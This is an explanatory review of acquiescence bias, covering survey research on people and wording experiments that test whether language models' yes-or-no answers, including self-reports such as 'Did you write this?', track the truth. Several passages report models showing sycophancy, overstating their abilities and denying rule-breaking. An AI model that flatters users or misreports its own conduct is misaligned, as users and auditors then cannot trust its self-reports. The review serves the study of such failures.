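# Acquiescence bias in language models answering yes-or-no questions about themselves

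## What acquiescence bias is and how it is measured in people

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, whether or not it is true. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied it in people since the middle of the twentieth century, because respondents who agree with everything skew a questionnaire's results in a predictable direction. The same concern now applies to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Users, developers and auditors ask these models yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether they wrote a text, know a fact, can do a task or broke a rule. The answer is a self-report, a model's own statement about itself, and it is informative only if the model would have answered differently had the truth been different.

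Suppose a teacher pastes a student's essay into a chatbot and asks, "Did you write this?", and the chatbot says yes. An instructor in Texas relied on replies like this in 2023. The reply may be correct, but if the chatbot would say yes to any essay, the teacher has learned nothing. The teacher can check by asking the same question about an essay the chatbot cannot have written, perhaps one from the teacher's own student days. This is a control question, one whose answer is already known, asked under the same conditions to see how readily those conditions alone produce a yes.

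Models often overstate what they can do, but they also often deny having written a text or broken a rule, so they don't agree with everything. To understand this mixed pattern, it helps to know how a model comes to answer yes or no, and what researchers have learned from more than seventy years of questionnaires about how people answer such questions.

### How a model arrives at a yes or a no

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Where the text ends in a yes-or-no question, "yes" and "no" are usually the leading candidates, and the contest between them comes down to one number, the logit difference: the score for "yes" minus the score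 for "no". If those two tokens are the only serious contenders, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit difference)).

A difference of 0 gives yes a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 2 gives about 88 percent, and a difference of −2 gives about 12 percent.

Any part of the text can change the logit difference between yes and no, including parts that have no bearing on the truth. Suppose a certain phrasing adds 1.5 to the difference for every question. A question that started at −1 moves to 0.5, which raises the probability of yes from 27 to 62 percent and makes yes the likelier answer. A question that started at −5 moves to −3.5, which raises the probability only from under 1 percent to about 3. The phrasing therefore matters most when the model is close to undecided. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which changes the text that the final logits depend on,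 but the answer still depends on the difference between those logits.

The scores come from two stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and then instruction tuning trains it to act as an assistant that follows requests. Either stage could bias the model towards "yes" or towards "no".

### Leans that look alike

A wrong yes can come from several different tendencies, and they call for different tests.

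Acquiescence bias is a tendency to agree with a proposition regardless of its content, whereas yes-bias is a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the truth, even where "yes" means disagreement. In ordinary questions "yes" means agreement, so both biases favour the same answer. A researcher can separate them by showing the statement "I wrote this text" and instructing respondents to answer "yes" to disagree and "no" to agree. Acquiescence bias then favours "no", while yes-bias still favours "yes". No-bias is a tendency to answer "no" whatever the truth.

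Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that makes the respondent look good. Its direction depends on the question, so it favours yes for "Did you vote?" and no for "Have you ever driven drunk?" *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews evidence on both. More people tell interviewers that they voted than the official returns can account for. In a study that checked answers against records, an average of 48 percent of people who had been charged with drunk driving failed to report it under ordinary methods of questioning. The study also used the randomised response technique, in which a chance device picks which of two questions the respondent answers and the interviewer never learns which. With this technique, 35 percent still failed to report the charge.

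Social desirability and acquiescence can bias answers to the same question in opposite directions. When a survey asks people whether they agree with a conspiracy theory, acquiescence inflates the count of believers. But believing in conspiracies also carries a stigma, and an experiment with 8,290 respondents in seven countries found that people under-report such beliefs when asked directly. The experiment was designed so that nobody had to admit to a particular belief. A survey estimate of 20 percent may contain both errors, partly cancelling each other out.

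A chatbot's yes may also come from sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user seems to believe or want. Sycophancy requires some hint of the user's view, as in "I'm fairly sure you wrote this, didn't you?", whereas acquiescence requires only a proposition. The two are not always easy to tell apart, because merely asking "Did you write this?" suggests that the asker thinks it possible.

### Opposite questions

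Researchers can in principle check answers to factual questions, such as whether a person voted, but not answers to opinion questions. Kalton and Schuman point out that researchers who study the wording of opinion questions therefore have to rely on consistency. These researchers run split-ballot experiments, in which they give different forms of a question to comparable samples and compare the results. If the results differ, they can tell that wording matters, but not which form came closer to what people think.

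The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser used this design to study acquiescence. They asked one sample whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime in the United States. They asked another sample whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Anyone who agrees with the first statement should disagree with the second, so the shares giving those answers should match. But 59.6 percent agreed with the first and only 43.2 percent disagreed with the second. The survey methodologist Jon Krosnick later put the average effect across many experiments of this general type at about 10 percent.

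Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), applied the design to political rumours and facts. They put 53 questions to respondents in the United States and China over six surveys. For each question, they randomly showed each respondent either the original statement ("Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump") or its negation. Calling the original true or the negation false counted as endorsing the claim, and "not sure" counted as not endorsing it. The original wording produced more endorsement on all but one of the 53 questions. In one of the largest gaps, 64 percent endorsed the claim that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016 when they saw the original wording, compared with 22 percent when they saw the negation. American respondents endorsed the claim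 that the Chinese government made the coronavirus as a weapon at nearly the same rate under both wordings. The exception was the question of whether the US government planned the September 11 attacks, where the negation produced 12.5 points more endorsement.

A statement and its supposed opposite often differ in more than the negation, but Hill and Roberts also found the bias in closely matched pairs. For 35 questions where the negation did little more than add or remove "not", the average bias was, if anything, larger (8.9 points, against 7.3 for the looser pairs). The bias also persisted when people were paid for correct answers.

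They also give a simple way to estimate the belief underneath. Let Y* be the share who hold a belief and δ the push from acquiescence. Then

endorsement under the original wording = Y* + δ,
endorsement under the negated wording = Y* − δ.

Half the sum of the two gives Y*, and half the difference gives δ. For the FBI question, Y* is 43 percent believers and δ is 21 points. For the crime statements, Y* is about 51 percent who blame individuals and δ is about 8 points. The calculation assumes that the push measured by δ is equally strong in both directions. Hill and Roberts say they have not tested this assumption, and they advise also reporting the results for each wording separately.

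The size of the bias can depend heavily on who is answering, as later work on one of their side results showed. They had originally reported more acquiescence among less educated people, in line with decades of earlier work. But the survey company had coded the missing education of 14 respondents as −3105, and with those 14 removed, the relation reversed, so that more educated people appeared more acquiescent. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, who had found the coding error, ran the experiment again in August 2025 for *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, using the same online platform and a panel with better-quality respondents. The average gap between wordings had been 14.7 points in the original data. In the new data it was 11.7 points on the same platform and 4.9 on the better panel, where the link with education disappeared. Cruz and colleagues conclude that the reversed relation came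 from inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom presumably claimed postgraduate degrees they did not have.

So perhaps two thirds of the effect on the cheaper platform came from people who were hardly reading. Random answering would not produce this effect, because a person who picks "true" or "false" at random endorses the original and negated versions equally often and creates no gap. Careless respondents widen the gap only if they tick "true" more than half the time. Among careful respondents, a gap of 4.9 points remained.

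Split ballots show acquiescence bias in a population. To detect it in an individual, researchers use a reversed pair, two questions with opposite meanings, such as "Are you usually happy?" and "Are you usually sad?" A consistent respondent says yes to exactly one. Carol Sigelman and colleagues used this method in 1981 in interviews with people with intellectual disabilities and found that many answered yes to both questions. The psychologist Douglas Jackson applied a similar method to a whole questionnaire, giving the same people a standard scale of authoritarian attitudes and a second version with every item reversed. People who scored high on one version tended to score high on the other, although consistent answers would have produced opposite scores.

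Sigelman's finding had practical consequences because clinicians and social services rely on interviews, but later work has complicated it. *Evaluating Acquiescence to Yes–No Questions in Fear Assessment* (Ramirez, 2005) found no difference in acquiescence between children with and without intellectual disability. Critics have also argued that the interview itself can contribute to contradictory answers. An interviewer who runs a conversation like a test, repeating a question when the answer seems off, gives the respondent reason to change it. Contradictory answers can therefore reflect the exchange as much as the person, and they need not all come from a single urge to agree.

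The way a question is asked can also affect answers about plain facts. Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone experiment that measured family income through a series of yes-or-no questions. One version began by asking whether the family's income was more than $5,000 and raised the figure until the respondent said no. Another began at $25,000 and lowered it until the respondent said yes. The rising version put 37.5 percent of families at $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7 percent in the falling version. This is not clean evidence of acquiescence, because a single answer ended each series, so a hasty no in the rising version would widen the gap just as a hasty yes in the falling version would. Still, the order of the questions moved the result by 26 percentage points, even though respondents presumably knew roughly what they earned.

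### Questions about things that do not exist

Another way to detect false yes answers is to ask about something nobody can know. In 1947 a market researcher named Sam Gill reported that 70 percent of people had chosen one of four possible opinions on the Metallic Metals Act, which did not exist. Survey textbooks often repeat the story, but the evidence for it is thin. Gill's article gave no sample size, and when Schuman and Presser looked for documentation decades later, they found none and advised treating the story as an anecdote. In their own experiments, about 30 percent of respondents gave an opinion when asked about two real but very obscure bills. That fell to 10 percent or less when the question explicitly offered "no opinion" as a choice.

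These people were not strictly acquiescing, since choosing one of four opinions is not agreeing with a proposition. Yes-or-no questions come closer to measuring acquiescence. In the survey behind *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, 11.9 percent of respondents claimed to know the meaning of "wuttlet", a word the researchers had made up. In the same survey, 12.2 percent said they could name from memory every senator who had ever served in the US Senate, and 5.8 percent reported having had a fatal heart attack. People who made such claims were also more likely to report swallowing cleaning products (the correlation was 0.44). When almost nobody has done something, even a small rate of false yeses will produce more false reports than true ones.

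Methodologists call an invented item of this kind a foil when they mix it in with real ones. Mixing them lets researchers tell knowledge from a habit of claiming it, and the psychologist Delroy Paulhus and a colleague built a test on this idea in 1990. Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming* explains that participants rate on a five-point scale how familiar they are with a long list of people, events and things, some of which do not exist. The most used early version had 150 academic items. Accuracy is a participant's ability to tell the real items from the foils, and bias is their overall readiness to claim familiarity. The two behave like separate traits. Accuracy correlates with IQ in every domain tried, while bias correlates with narcissism, but only in domains that the person cares about.

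That last detail suggests that a yes to a foil is often more than a reflex. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found that people who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of made-up financial concepts, even after controlling for what they actually knew. The link was specific to each domain, with people who rated their knowledge of biology highly tending to make false claims about biology. Warning participants that some items were fictitious did not weaken the link. This is evidence against the idea that they were merely showing off, since they would then have had good reason to stop when they might be caught. In the last experiment, raising people's opinion of their own geographical knowledge led them to claim familiarity with places that do not exist. People seem to reason from a general picture of themselves ("I know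 this subject") to the particular item. On a questionnaire made up only of foils, answers produced this way look exactly like acquiescence. Telling the two apart requires real items and items from other domains.

### Separating knowledge from lean

The mathematics for this comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. It uses the hit rate, which is how often a person answers yes when the correct answer is yes, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often they answer yes when the correct answer is no.

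The theory pictures each item as giving the respondent some strength of evidence, say a feeling of familiarity. The feeling is noisy, but on average it is stronger for true items than for false ones. The respondent says yes whenever it passes a threshold. Two things then determine the answers: how far apart the averages for true and false items lie, and where the respondent has put the threshold. The first is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the second is the criterion, c:

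d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of the standard normal distribution lies, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means that the respondent cannot tell true from false. A negative c means a lean towards yes, a positive c means a lean towards no, and a c of zero means no lean.

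Suppose one respondent says yes to 90 percent of the true items and 70 percent of the false ones. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.70) is 0.52, d′ is about 0.76 and c is about −0.90. A second respondent says yes to 60 percent of the true items and 31 percent of the false ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.31) is −0.50, d′ is about 0.75 and c is about 0.12.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct, if half the items are true | Correct, if 90% are true |
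|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 | 60% | 84% |
| Second respondent | 60% | 31% | 0.75 | 0.12 | 64.5% | 61% |

The two respondents tell true from false almost equally well, but the first leans strongly toward yes, while the second has only a slight lean. The last two columns show why the percentage of correct answers is a poor substitute for these measures. The second respondent scores slightly higher on a balanced list, but the first scores much higher on a list where nine in ten items are true, simply by answering yes so often.

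The lean also changes how informative a single answer is. On the balanced list, the first respondent's yes answers are right 56 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing, while their no answers are right 75 percent of the time. A no from someone who nearly always says yes is therefore more informative than a yes. For the second respondent, the figures are 66 percent for yes and 63 percent for no.

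The formulas assume that the noise follows a normal curve and is equally wide for true and false items. They can't be applied directly when a respondent says yes to all or none of the items of one kind, because z of 0 or 1 is infinite, and analysts then have to move the rate slightly away from 0 or 1 by some convention. A negative c indicates a lean towards yes but doesn't explain it. Someone who has grounds to think that most of the items are true should say yes in doubtful cases, and doing so isn't bias. Both measures also require false items as well as true ones, because a researcher who asks only about things the respondent really did gets a hit rate but no false-alarm rate to compare it with.

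### Why people agree

The oldest explanation is that people defer to the interviewer. They treat an interview as a conversation, in which contradicting someone is rude, especially someone who represents a university. On this account, people of lower social status should acquiesce more, which some studies have found and several others have not. Deference to an interviewer also cannot fully explain the bias, since Hill and Roberts's respondents answered on a screen with no interviewer present.

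Most survey methodologists now attribute acquiescence to low effort, which they call satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough. A respondent who is tired or bored may look only for reasons in favour of the statement and stop after finding one, and a respondent who is even more bored may not search memory at all. This explanation fits the large difference that Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein found between a careless panel and a careful one. It also fits the earlier findings, collected in *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns*, that people with lower cognitive ability give more acquiescent answers in personality questionnaires, if the questions take them more effort. It fits less well with the finding that cash rewards do not remove the effect, though a reward for a right answer does little for someone who has no idea what the right answer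 is.

Laziness alone would explain careless answers, but not why they lean towards yes. The reason may lie in how people understand statements. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* summarises an account, which goes back to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, that understanding a statement already involves accepting it. Rejecting it is a second step, which takes effort and can be skipped. If that is right, respondents who stop early will answer yes. The account explains the direction of the bias and is compatible with low effort, which explains who shows it and when.

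These explanations are about people who get tired, try to be polite and want to finish the survey. It is unclear how far the explanations apply to language models, but survey researchers' remedies do not depend on which one is right.

### Remedies and what they cost

Uncorrected acquiescence bias inflates the percentage of people who agree, and if some groups acquiesce more than others, it also produces false relationships. In the 1950s researchers believed that less educated Americans were markedly more authoritarian, based on questionnaires in which agreeing with any item counted as authoritarian. *The American Voter* (1960) showed that less educated people's greater readiness to agree with anything accounted for the finding. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* examined 160 tests of how agree-disagree scales relate to other measures and found that acquiescence still distorts those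 relationships and can even turn a positive one negative.

The standard precaution against acquiescence bias is to reverse half the items. Agreement then counts towards the trait in half the questions and against it in the other half, so someone who agrees with everything scores in the middle. This works for group averages but may do little for individual scores, because a middle score is as arbitrary as a high one for someone who wasn't reading the questions. Reversed items are also hard to write. "I am not unhappy" does not mean the same as "I am happy", and respondents who skim will miss a "not". Using both wordings of each question lengthens the questionnaire, or halves the sample for each wording if respondents see only one. Some statistical models try to remove the effect of wording afterwards, but *Modeling Wording Effects* tested one family of them and found that they did not help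 recover individuals' uncontaminated scores.

The other main remedy is to replace agree-disagree questions with questions that name both options. "Do you agree that individuals are more to blame for crime?" becomes "Which is more to blame, individuals or social conditions?", so neither answer counts as agreeing. Kalton and Schuman report that changing "Do you favour X?" to "Do you favour or oppose X?" generally makes only a small difference, whereas spelling out a real alternative often makes a large one. But the alternative adds content of its own. Someone who writes "or social conditions" has decided what the opposite of blaming individuals is, and has ruled out blaming both. A related format drops the statement and asks for an amount, so that "I often feel sad" becomes "How often do you feel sad?", with answers from never to always. This may not help. In a comparison on user-experience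 questionnaires, 12 of 14 items showed no significant difference between the two formats. On the other two, the agree-disagree version gave lower ratings, whereas acquiescence would have raised them.

When a question names both options, their order can also affect the answer. On printed lists, the first option seems to have a slight advantage. When options were read aloud, respondents in older experiments favoured the last one mentioned, but those in four later experiments by Kalton and colleagues favoured the first, by around 2 percent. That effect is much smaller than the 16-point difference between the two crime statements, and researchers can cancel it by reversing the order for half the respondents.

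## Experiments that change only the wording of the question

A language model normally starts each new conversation with no memory of the last, so a researcher can ask it the same question in five wordings, dozens of times each, and attribute any consistent difference in the answers to the wording. Surveys of people can't repeat a question as often, because people remember having answered it. Most experiments that change only the wording ask models about contracts, opinions or everyday facts, and few ask about the model itself. They still matter for self-reports, because the form of a yes-or-no question may affect the answer to "Did you write this?" in the same way it affects an answer about a contract clause.

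### Questions that invite agreement

In an early test, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*) rewrote 176 two-option questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys to suggest the first option. One question originally asked whether the coronavirus outbreak had left the United States more united or more divided. The new version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now" and offered yes and no as answers. They collected 50 answers to each version from each of nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. Six models chose the suggested option significantly more often, by 2 to 19 percentage points. One chose it 12 points less often, and two showed no significant change.

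The study also tested typing errors, which do not change people's answers but did change the models' answers, sometimes by more than the suggestion did. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved 5.5 points towards the first option when the question invited agreement, but scrambling the letters inside words moved it by up to 29 points the other way. The 5.5-point shift is therefore weak evidence of acquiescence in this model. The evidence is better for the three models built on the largest version of Llama 2. They moved 7, 11 and 19 points towards the suggestion, and none of the typing errors significantly changed their answers to these questions.

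"Wouldn't you agree" is awkward wording for such a test because, as Braun (2025) points out in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, it is not always clear whether "yes" to a negative question expresses agreement or disagreement. The rewriting also made two changes at once, replacing a choice between two options with a yes-or-no question and adding a push towards one answer.

### A reported lean towards "no"

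Braun separated these changes. The experiment used 7,595 questions about legal texts, drawn from nine tasks, seven of them in English, one in German and one in Polish. Five models, the best known of them GPT-4o, answered each question in five wordings, as in this example about a contract clause:

- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this?", to be answered "Valid" or "Void"
- Plain: "Is this clause valid?"
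- Agree: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Negated: "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Disagree: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

A model with acquiescence bias should choose an answer (here "valid") more often once the question proposes it. Braun found the reverse in English. When the plain yes-or-no question replaced the neutral one, answers equivalent to the other option rose by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. "No" also seemed to gain in the "disagree" version for four of the five models, although "no" there means "valid". Braun concluded that the models have a bias towards the word "no", whatever it means. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

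The published counts do not support that conclusion. Braun compared the number of "no" answers in every version with the number of B answers in the neutral version. That comparison is right for the first three yes-or-no wordings, where "no" means B, but in the "disagree" version "no" means A and should be compared with the number of A answers. In the neutral version, Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 2,915 of the 3,394 English questions and B for 479. It answered "no" to the "disagree" version 1,390 times, which is nearly three times the B count but only about half the A count. When "no" is compared with the option it stands for, all five models chose B more often under all four wordings than in the neutral version. Because choosing B meant answering "no" in three wordings and "yes" in the fourth, a preference for the word "no" cannot explain the shift.

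The table gives the English results as percentages of all questions. Option A was the correct answer to 49.5 percent of them.

| Model | Chose A, neutral | Yes, plain | Yes, agree | Yes, negated | Yes, disagree | Agree + disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 59 | 67 | 75 | 59 | 126 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 38 | 42 | 49 | 78 | 120 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 71 | 75 | 80 | 53 | 128 |
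| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 37 | 38 | 42 | 92 | 130 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 37 | 42 | 47 | 57 | 98 |

The neutral version produced the unusual results. Four of the five models chose A far too often there, so almost any change of wording would have increased the share of B answers. Braun always listed A first in the neutral version, and a preference for the first option could explain the excess, though probably not all of it, because "yes" also came before "no" in the other versions. The answer labels may matter too. One task asked whether a clause stops a party from soliciting the other side's customers. Its neutral and plain versions used the same question and differed only in the permitted answers. Offered "Restricted" or "Unrestricted", all five models answered "Restricted" for all 84 clauses, though only half contained the restriction. Offered "Yes" or "No", they got between 94 and 98 percent right.

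Across all the English tasks, the plain yes-or-no question made four of the five models 12 to 22 points more accurate and the fifth 2 points less accurate. For those four, the move towards "no" largely corrected errors.

Comparing the yes-or-no wordings with each other avoids the faulty baseline and gives a pattern that looks more like the human one. All five models answered "yes" more often to "Do you agree" than to the plain question, and more often still to "Don't you agree". The total rise ranged from 5 to 16 points and averaged 10, close to Krosnick's estimate for people. Part of this rise depends on the ambiguous negative question, but "Do you agree" alone added 1 to 8 points.

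"Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" also form a reversed pair, so a consistent respondent's yes rates for the two should add up to 100 percent. For four models they add up to between 120 and 130 percent, which indicates a lean towards "yes", while GPT-4o shows almost no lean. This result depends on whether Braun swapped yes and no when counting the "disagree" answers. The paper's description of the method implies a swap, but the labels in its main table imply none. The accuracy figures suggest that the labels are correct. GPT-4o is listed as getting 5 percent of the 84 solicitation clauses right in the "disagree" version, compared with 92 to 100 percent in the other yes-or-no versions, and a score so far below chance suggests reversed scoring. If the counts were swapped, the sums would run from 46 to 123 percent, with two models above 100 and three below, so the models would not all lean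 towards "no" under either reading.

Comparing the models' answers with the correct ones gives a more direct check. On the plain question, where the correct answer was yes 49.5 percent of the time, two models answered yes too often (59 and 71 percent) and three too rarely (37 or 38 percent). Gemma's signal detection criterion was about −0.80, a strong lean towards yes, and GPT-4o's was about 0.53, a clear lean towards no. Much of each lean came from a single task. Of Gemma's 794 false yeses, 564 were about whether a sentence defines a term, and of GPT-4o's 537 false noes, 414 were about whether a clause caps liability.

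### Leans that change with the questions

A lean that varies by task would be hard to correct with one adjustment per model. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested this on two sets of about 2,000 questions each, in which exactly half the correct answers are yes. The first set is about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana, or a trolley, basks in the sun. The second gives a sentence of context before each question, for example that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and then asks whether Chao is helping Yan. The 16 open models came from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo), and half of them had gone through instruction tuning. Bhatt and Ivanova took each answer from the model's scores for "yes" and "no" and summarised the lean as

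bias = (yes answers − no answers) / questions.

The score runs from −1 (always no) to +1 (always yes). On a balanced set it equals the hit rate plus the false-alarm rate minus 1. A respondent with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 70 percent therefore scores +0.60.

When the models saw only the question, all four families leaned towards yes on the general-knowledge set, and three of the four leaned towards no on the set with context. Adding a short instruction and two worked examples, one answered yes and one no, reduced the lean in every family except MPT, and sometimes reversed it. On general knowledge, the MPT models went from leaning slightly towards yes to leaning towards no. Within a family, all four models leaned the same way on a given set with a given prompt, so these reversals are unlikely to be noise. The instruction-tuned models were on average less biased than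 their untuned versions, by 0.04 to 0.17 on the bias score.

Bhatt and Ivanova also tried two corrections to the logit difference between "yes" and "no", which determines the model's answer. The "generic" correction assumes that the model has a fixed preference for one word. It measures the logit difference when the model has seen no question, and subtracts it from the difference for every question. The "specific" correction subtracts the average difference over 80 percent of a question set from each difference in the remaining 20 percent, and repeats this with different splits until every question has been corrected. If the average on a balanced set is +1.2, a question with a difference of +0.8 ends up at −0.4, and its answer changes from yes to no.

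The generic correction overshot in three of the four combinations of question set and prompt, and it lowered average accuracy in the same three. In one of them, it left an average bias about as large as the original in the opposite direction. The specific correction removed 91 to 106 percent of the average bias and raised accuracy by 1 to 7 percent in relative terms. The bias evidently depends on the kind of question and the format as well as on the model.

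The specific correction is hard to apply to self-reports because it requires a set of similar questions for which the proportion of true yeses is known. An adjustment learned from questions about iguanas may be wrong for questions about authorship. Researchers can build a balanced set of authorship questions from texts the model did and did not write, but they can't build one for questions whose true answers are unknown.

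### The choice of neutral question

The models in the experiments above date from 2025 or earlier. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models released over about four years, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The questions concern 20 everyday decisions with no correct answer. For example, a user naming a cat asks either "Is Luna the better choice?" or "Luna is the better choice, right?", and the model may reply only yes or no. Parikh also asked about the other name, Willow, so that a model's preference between the two cancels out.

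Adding "right?" to the question lowered the average share of yes answers from 48 to 41 percent. Thirty-five models agreed significantly less often than with the neutral question, and eight agreed more. The older models were more likely to go along with the user. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with "right?", while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often.

Other suggestive wordings still raised agreement in the newer models, however. Changing "right?" to "maybe?" raised it to 68 percent. A plain statement of preference ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised it in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. A general tendency to agree with propositions would not explain these results, because all three additions indicate which answer the user is considering, yet one lowers agreement and two raise it.

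The result also depended on the neutral question used for comparison:

| Neutral question | Yes, neutral | Yes, "right?" | Models agreeing significantly less / more with "right?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 35 / 8 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 14 / 12 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 81 / 0 |

The same models look evenly split in the second row and almost uniformly resistant in the third. Most of the difference comes from the neutral question, which drew between 31 and 71 percent yes answers. Braun's experiment had the same weakness, because it also measured bias as a change from a baseline, so anything peculiar about the baseline affected the result.

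Parikh then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, alternating which letter meant yes. Of the 49 models that had clearly agreed less with "right?", 48 still did so. Among the models that had agreed more with "right?", much of the increase disappeared. It fell from 24 points to 6 for Phi-4 and from 16 points to zero for Qwen 2.5 72B. Some of what looked like agreement with the user was therefore a habit of answering "yes". The study is limited because "no" can also be a way of declining to answer. In a sample of longer replies that opened with "no", about half were refusals or amounted to "it depends".

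### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

A model that answers "yes" is at once accepting the proposition, using a particular word, and choosing the option listed first or second in the prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these independently in 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, for a total of 23 configurations when different reasoning settings are counted separately. The study used 20 established moral dilemmas, 18 of them in the main analysis. Each pits a course of action that does harm for a greater good against one that follows a moral rule. The questions ask what the model itself approves of, so they are closer to self-reports than questions about contracts are.

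The basic unit is a reversed pair, "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", about the same course. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the course when "yes" favours it, and p₋ the share that favour it when "no" does. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1,
pull = p₊ − p₋.

Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 30 percent of the time and yes to "Do you oppose?" 20 percent of the time. It favours the course in 30 percent of its answers to the first question and 80 percent to the second. Its stance is +0.10, close to neutral, and its pull is −0.50, a strong lean towards "no". Hill and Roberts separated belief from acquiescence similarly, using a sum and a difference.

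The pull still mixes word and position. Huang therefore asked every question twice, once with "yes" listed before "no" and once with "no" first. A preference for a word stays the same when the order changes, while a preference for a position reverses, so

word = ½ (pull with yes first + pull with no first),
position = ½ (pull with yes first − pull with no first).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull, −0.91 with "yes" listed first. A consistent respondent would say yes to half of the combined "approve" and "oppose" questions, and a pull of −0.91 means Sonnet said yes to fewer than 5 percent of them. With "no" listed first, the pull was −0.49, so the word component is −0.70 and the position component is −0.21. This model had some missing data, so the exact values are less certain than the direction.

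Even the word component could reflect a preference for either the word "yes" or the act of affirming. To tell these apart, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant what, which came first, and whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". Huang calls the preference for affirming that remains "verdict attachment". It comes closest to acquiescence bias as survey researchers define it, whereas a preference for the word itself corresponds to yes-bias or no-bias.

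The models with the largest overall pull had almost no verdict attachment. For Sonnet 4.5 it was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an overall pull of −0.08 on yes-or-no questions, also indistinguishable from zero, so it would have passed an ordinary test with opposite questions. But its verdict attachment with neutral labels was +0.42, the largest of any configuration. This means it affirmed about 71 percent of the time, where a consistent respondent would affirm 50 percent. Huang found the effect in this model with every set of labels and every reasoning setting he tried, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

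Luna may be biased toward affirming and against the word "yes", with the two biases cancelling out in ordinary questions. But the two measurements come from different formats, and the bias toward affirming may instead be weaker when the answers are "yes" and "no". Either way, a model that does well on opposite yes-or-no questions may still show acquiescence in another format.

All 23 configurations had at least one component distinguishable from zero. With so many estimates and no adjustment for their number, some will be false positives, but the largest are too large for that. Reasoning before answering reduced the biggest effects but did not remove bias in general. Sonnet 4.5's overall pull moved towards zero by 0.70. Luna's stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 as the reasoning setting rose, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Even when reasoning was requested at the low setting,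 Claude Sonnet 5 produced none in 99 percent of trials.

The bias was concentrated in dilemmas on which the model was nearly undecided. Huang established this with ratings on numerical scales, which involve no yes or no. The rating of one course minus the rating of its alternative gives a stance θ between −1 and +1, and the chance of favouring the course in a pair of opposite questions is then roughly

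p± = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)).

Here m is how far the wording shifts the model's answer, and s is how gradually the answer changes as θ changes. When θ is far from zero, a shift of m has little effect on the answer, just as a phrasing that adds 1.5 to the logit difference has little effect on a question that started at −5.

A small average bias can therefore have different causes. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning seems to be robust, since 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it and the estimated shift from the answer word was still only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash had only three close calls, and in the fitted model its small average results from two large biases in opposite directions. A model that answers consistently where it has a settled view may still be easy to sway on other questions, which could well include whether it noticed something in its own processing.

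Huang's last experiment replaced yes-or-no answers with open-ended ones. Models from 21 of the configurations stated what they would do, and a second model classified each decision. Two classifying models from different companies agreed on 99.3 percent of about 23,000 answers. They never assigned opposite decisions and disagreed only about whether an answer committed to one. The resulting stances correlated with the numerical ratings at a median of 0.87, and equally closely with the stances calculated from the balanced yes-or-no questions. The three methods therefore gave similar results, although they have different weaknesses.

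Free text was a good remedy here because the prompt described both courses of action. A prompt such as "Tell me in your own words whether you wrote this" doesn't supply answer words, but it still proposes only one possibility, that the model wrote the text.

### Personality questionnaires with reversed items

Researchers have also given models psychologists' personality questionnaires, which already contain reversed items. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) used them to measure agreement. The study first converted every answer so that a higher number meant more of the trait. On a five-point scale, this turns a 5 on a reversed item into a 1. The study then calculated "agree bias" by subtracting the average for the reversed items from the average for the ordinary ones. The result is 0 for someone who treats the two kinds of item as opposites and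 4 for someone who always picks the strongest agreement.

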